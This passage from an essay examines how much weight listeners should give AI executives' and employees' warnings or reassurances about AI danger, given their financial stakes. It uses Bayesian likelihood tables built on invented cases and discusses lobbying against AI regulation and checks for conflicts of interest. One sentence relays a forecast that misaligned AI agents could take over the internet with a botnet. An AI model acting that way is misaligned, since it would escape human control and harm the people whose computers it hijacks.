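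Political spending is more informative, since it costs something. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million committed to fighting strict AI rules, from backers including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic put $20 million into an opposing group in February 2026. These sums suggest that the investors and executives with the most to spend expected strict rules to cost them money, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole invented the danger to get itself regulated.

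Spending against AI regulation does not show that the spenders thought AI was safe. A person can fear AI and still dislike a particular bill. Executives can also change their minds about regulation while still seeing the same danger. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda came to see his improvised crackdown as worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed. They may simply have wanted rules they could plan around.

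### What one insider's word is worth

An umbrella seller has a reason to forecast rain, but his motive has no effect on the weather. It does affect how much a listener should learn from his forecast, because a seller who predicts rain every morning would have predicted it on a dry day too.

Likelihood ratios make this exact. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's next model is dangerous, and then asks Marta, an engineer there with a lot of unvested shares. If the model is safe, engineers in her position say so 99% of the time. If it is dangerous, 80% of them still say it is safe. They may have fooled themselves, or be frightened, or be lying; the arithmetic is the same. For 1,000 such companies, the expected answers are:

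| | Engineer reassures | Engineer warns |
|---|---|---|
| 200 dangerous models | 160 | 40 |
| 800 safe models | 792 | 8 |
| Share of models that are dangerous | 17% | 83% |

If Marta reassures the listener, the listener's estimate of the chance of danger falls only from 20% to about 17%. If she warns, it rises to about 83%. The listener starts at odds of 1 to 4. A reassurance multiplies these odds by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, while a warning multiplies them by 0.20/0.01, or 20.

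Marta's reassurance is still evidence of safety, though very weak evidence. An AI company employee's denial of danger would suggest a cover-up only if employees were more likely to reassure people about dangerous models than about safe ones, yet people sometimes treat it that way. A listener who discounts a biased speaker should go back to their earlier estimate of roughly 20%, not raise it to 50%.

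Marta's warning is persuasive because she had reason not to give it. American courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand statements that damaged the speaker's own interests, on the theory that people rarely make such statements unless they believe them. But a sincere speaker can still be wrong, and the 83% depends heavily on the assumption that only 1% of engineers raise false alarms. Some do so because they are anxious by temperament, misread a test or have a grudge against their manager. If 5% of engineers would warn about a safe model, Marta's warning raises the probability that the model is dangerous to only 50%.

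The weight of Marta's warning also depends on how the listener came to hear it. In a company with 1,000 engineers like her, about 10 would warn if the model were safe and about 200 if it were dangerous. A journalist looking for one worried engineer would find one either way, so readers would learn almost nothing from a single interview about whether the model is dangerous. They would need to know how many engineers the journalist asked, or how many of the 1,000 were worried. The same caution applies to a widely reported resignation from a company with more than 5,000 employees.

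### When warnings pay too

Marta's stake pushed her in one direction, but other people face different pressures. The table shows four invented cases, each again starting from a 20% chance of danger.

| Speaker | Warns if safe | Warns if dangerous | Danger after reassurance | Danger after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 10% | 80% | 5% | 67% |
| Gains by reassuring (Marta) | 1% | 20% | 17% | 83% |
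| Can gain either way | 30% | 60% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Gains by warning | 80% | 99% | 1% | 24% |

If warnings bring Marta's company publicity, recruits and helpful regulation, the third row applies, and her warning raises a listener's estimate of the chance of danger only to 33%. If she would be just as likely to warn about a safe model as a dangerous one, her warning should not change that estimate.

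The last row could describe a fundraiser for a safety organisation. Her warning hardly changes the listener's estimate of the chance of danger, but if she said the model was safe, the estimate would fall to about 1%. By the same logic, if Yudkowsky said AI was probably harmless, that would deserve more attention than his next warning. Reassurance from sceptics who have no money in AI is also informative. It lowers the estimate to 5%, compared with 17% for Marta's, which is a good reason for surveys to report these sceptics' views separately.

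Which row fits Amodei is a matter of judgment. His warnings may help Anthropic recruit people who care about safety, and a slowdown could protect its lead. They could also frighten customers, invite rules that hurt the company and annoy a president who has called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". A listener who can't decide between the second row and the third should end up somewhere between 33% and 83% after a warning from him. Most of the public dispute over his sincerity is about where in that wide range a listener should be.

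He had also publicly given some form of his 2026 warnings before, so a listener who already knew his views should not count each new essay as independent evidence.

### A hundred colleagues with the same shares

If the listener also asks a hundred of Marta's colleagues and they all say the model is safe, their answers should reassure the listener far less than a hundred independent answers would. The colleagues own the same shares, work for the same managers, read the same internal reports and eat lunch together, so whatever led Marta to reassure the listener wrongly probably affected them too. If their answers were independent, each one would multiply the odds of danger by 0.81 again, and the chance of danger would fall from 20% to about one in seven billion.

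At the opposite extreme, all hundred always give the same answer because one memo from management or one flawed test determines what everyone thinks. The hundred answers then provide no more evidence than Marta's alone, so the chance of danger is still 17%.

Something in between is more realistic, and it can produce a surprising result. Suppose that when a model is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that the shared stake leads everyone to reassure. Otherwise the engineers answer independently, and 60% of them reassure. On average this still gives the original 80%. When a model is safe, each engineer independently has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Then:

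- if the model is dangerous, the chance that all hundred reassure is almost exactly 50%
- if the model is safe, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%

Unanimous reassurance now raises the chance of danger from 20% to about 25%. We would usually expect at least one worrier in a safe company of that size, so complete agreement suggests that something is stopping people from thinking or speaking freely. This result depends on the numbers, and in particular on the assumption that false alarms are independent. But it is a reason to be more comfortable with a company where ninety-seven people are calm and three argue with them than with one where all hundred are calm.

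The same correction applies to warnings. A hundred safety researchers who trained under the same few people, rely on the same donors and read the same forums should count as fewer than a hundred independent witnesses. Karpf notes that AI safety is a very small world. A chemist, an economist and a retired general who examined the evidence separately might add more than another ninety-seven safety researchers would.

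### Checks a listener can use

A listener can begin by asking what the speaker owns. "I work at OpenAI" is a poor disclosure, because one employee may have sold all their stock and another may have $5 million of it vesting next spring. A useful disclosure would cover shares and options, vesting dates, investments in competitors, grants, consulting fees and any agreement that limits what the speaker may say. Safety organisations should name their largest donors. Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Karpf asks who would pay the outsiders that Amodei wants to place inside AI companies, and thinks that badly paid ones would soon apply for jobs at the companies they were checking.

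Listeners have investments too. Axios reported in July 2026 that AI stocks made up roughly 40% of the American stock market and that about a third of American wealth depended on them. A reader with a pension fund may be hoping for good news about AI without realising it.

Listeners can also check what a speaker gives up. A company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down if nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but a lot by slowing down alone, as does an employee who resigns before any shares vest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A listener could ask him which products were delayed, for how long and how much revenue was lost, and could ask a competitor whether it noticed. Anthropic's decision to let evaluators in regardless of what its rivals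 did is better evidence than the essay, though not conclusive, since the company had less to change than others and could end the arrangement.

Musk has proposed that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's models before release, because they have an incentive to find faults. They would also have an incentive to invent faults, so a third party would need to be able to reproduce each one.

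Specific predictions let a listener check a speaker's judgment later, whatever the speaker's motives were. In April 2024, Zuckerberg said that nothing his company or others would be working on in the next year was close to posing an existential risk. The claim was clear, and the year passed without a catastrophe. He deserves only some credit for it, because most people who worry about AI would have expected the same. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave a date, but "could be capable" is hard to check. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, he can say that the safeguards worked. He could make the claim testable by naming a task on a sealed network that he expects the agents to manage by then.

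Finally, a listener can judge the argument separately from the person making it. Zuckerberg has said that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm and so already have reason to be careful. In other words, fear of lawsuits will keep AI safe. That is fairly convincing for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, because a company worth $1.5 trillion could not pay for it, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue. Sacks makes nearly the same argument, and his version has the same strengths and the same weakness.

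Amodei's case for slowing down can also be considered without his name attached. The claim is that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would allow researchers to make them much safer. That depends on whether the companies would spend the time on safety, whether the research would succeed and whether anyone outside the agreement would catch up in the meantime. A listener can investigate all three without deciding whether Amodei is a good man. But a speaker may have left out evidence, such as test results that only the company has seen, and for that the listener still has to trust somebody.
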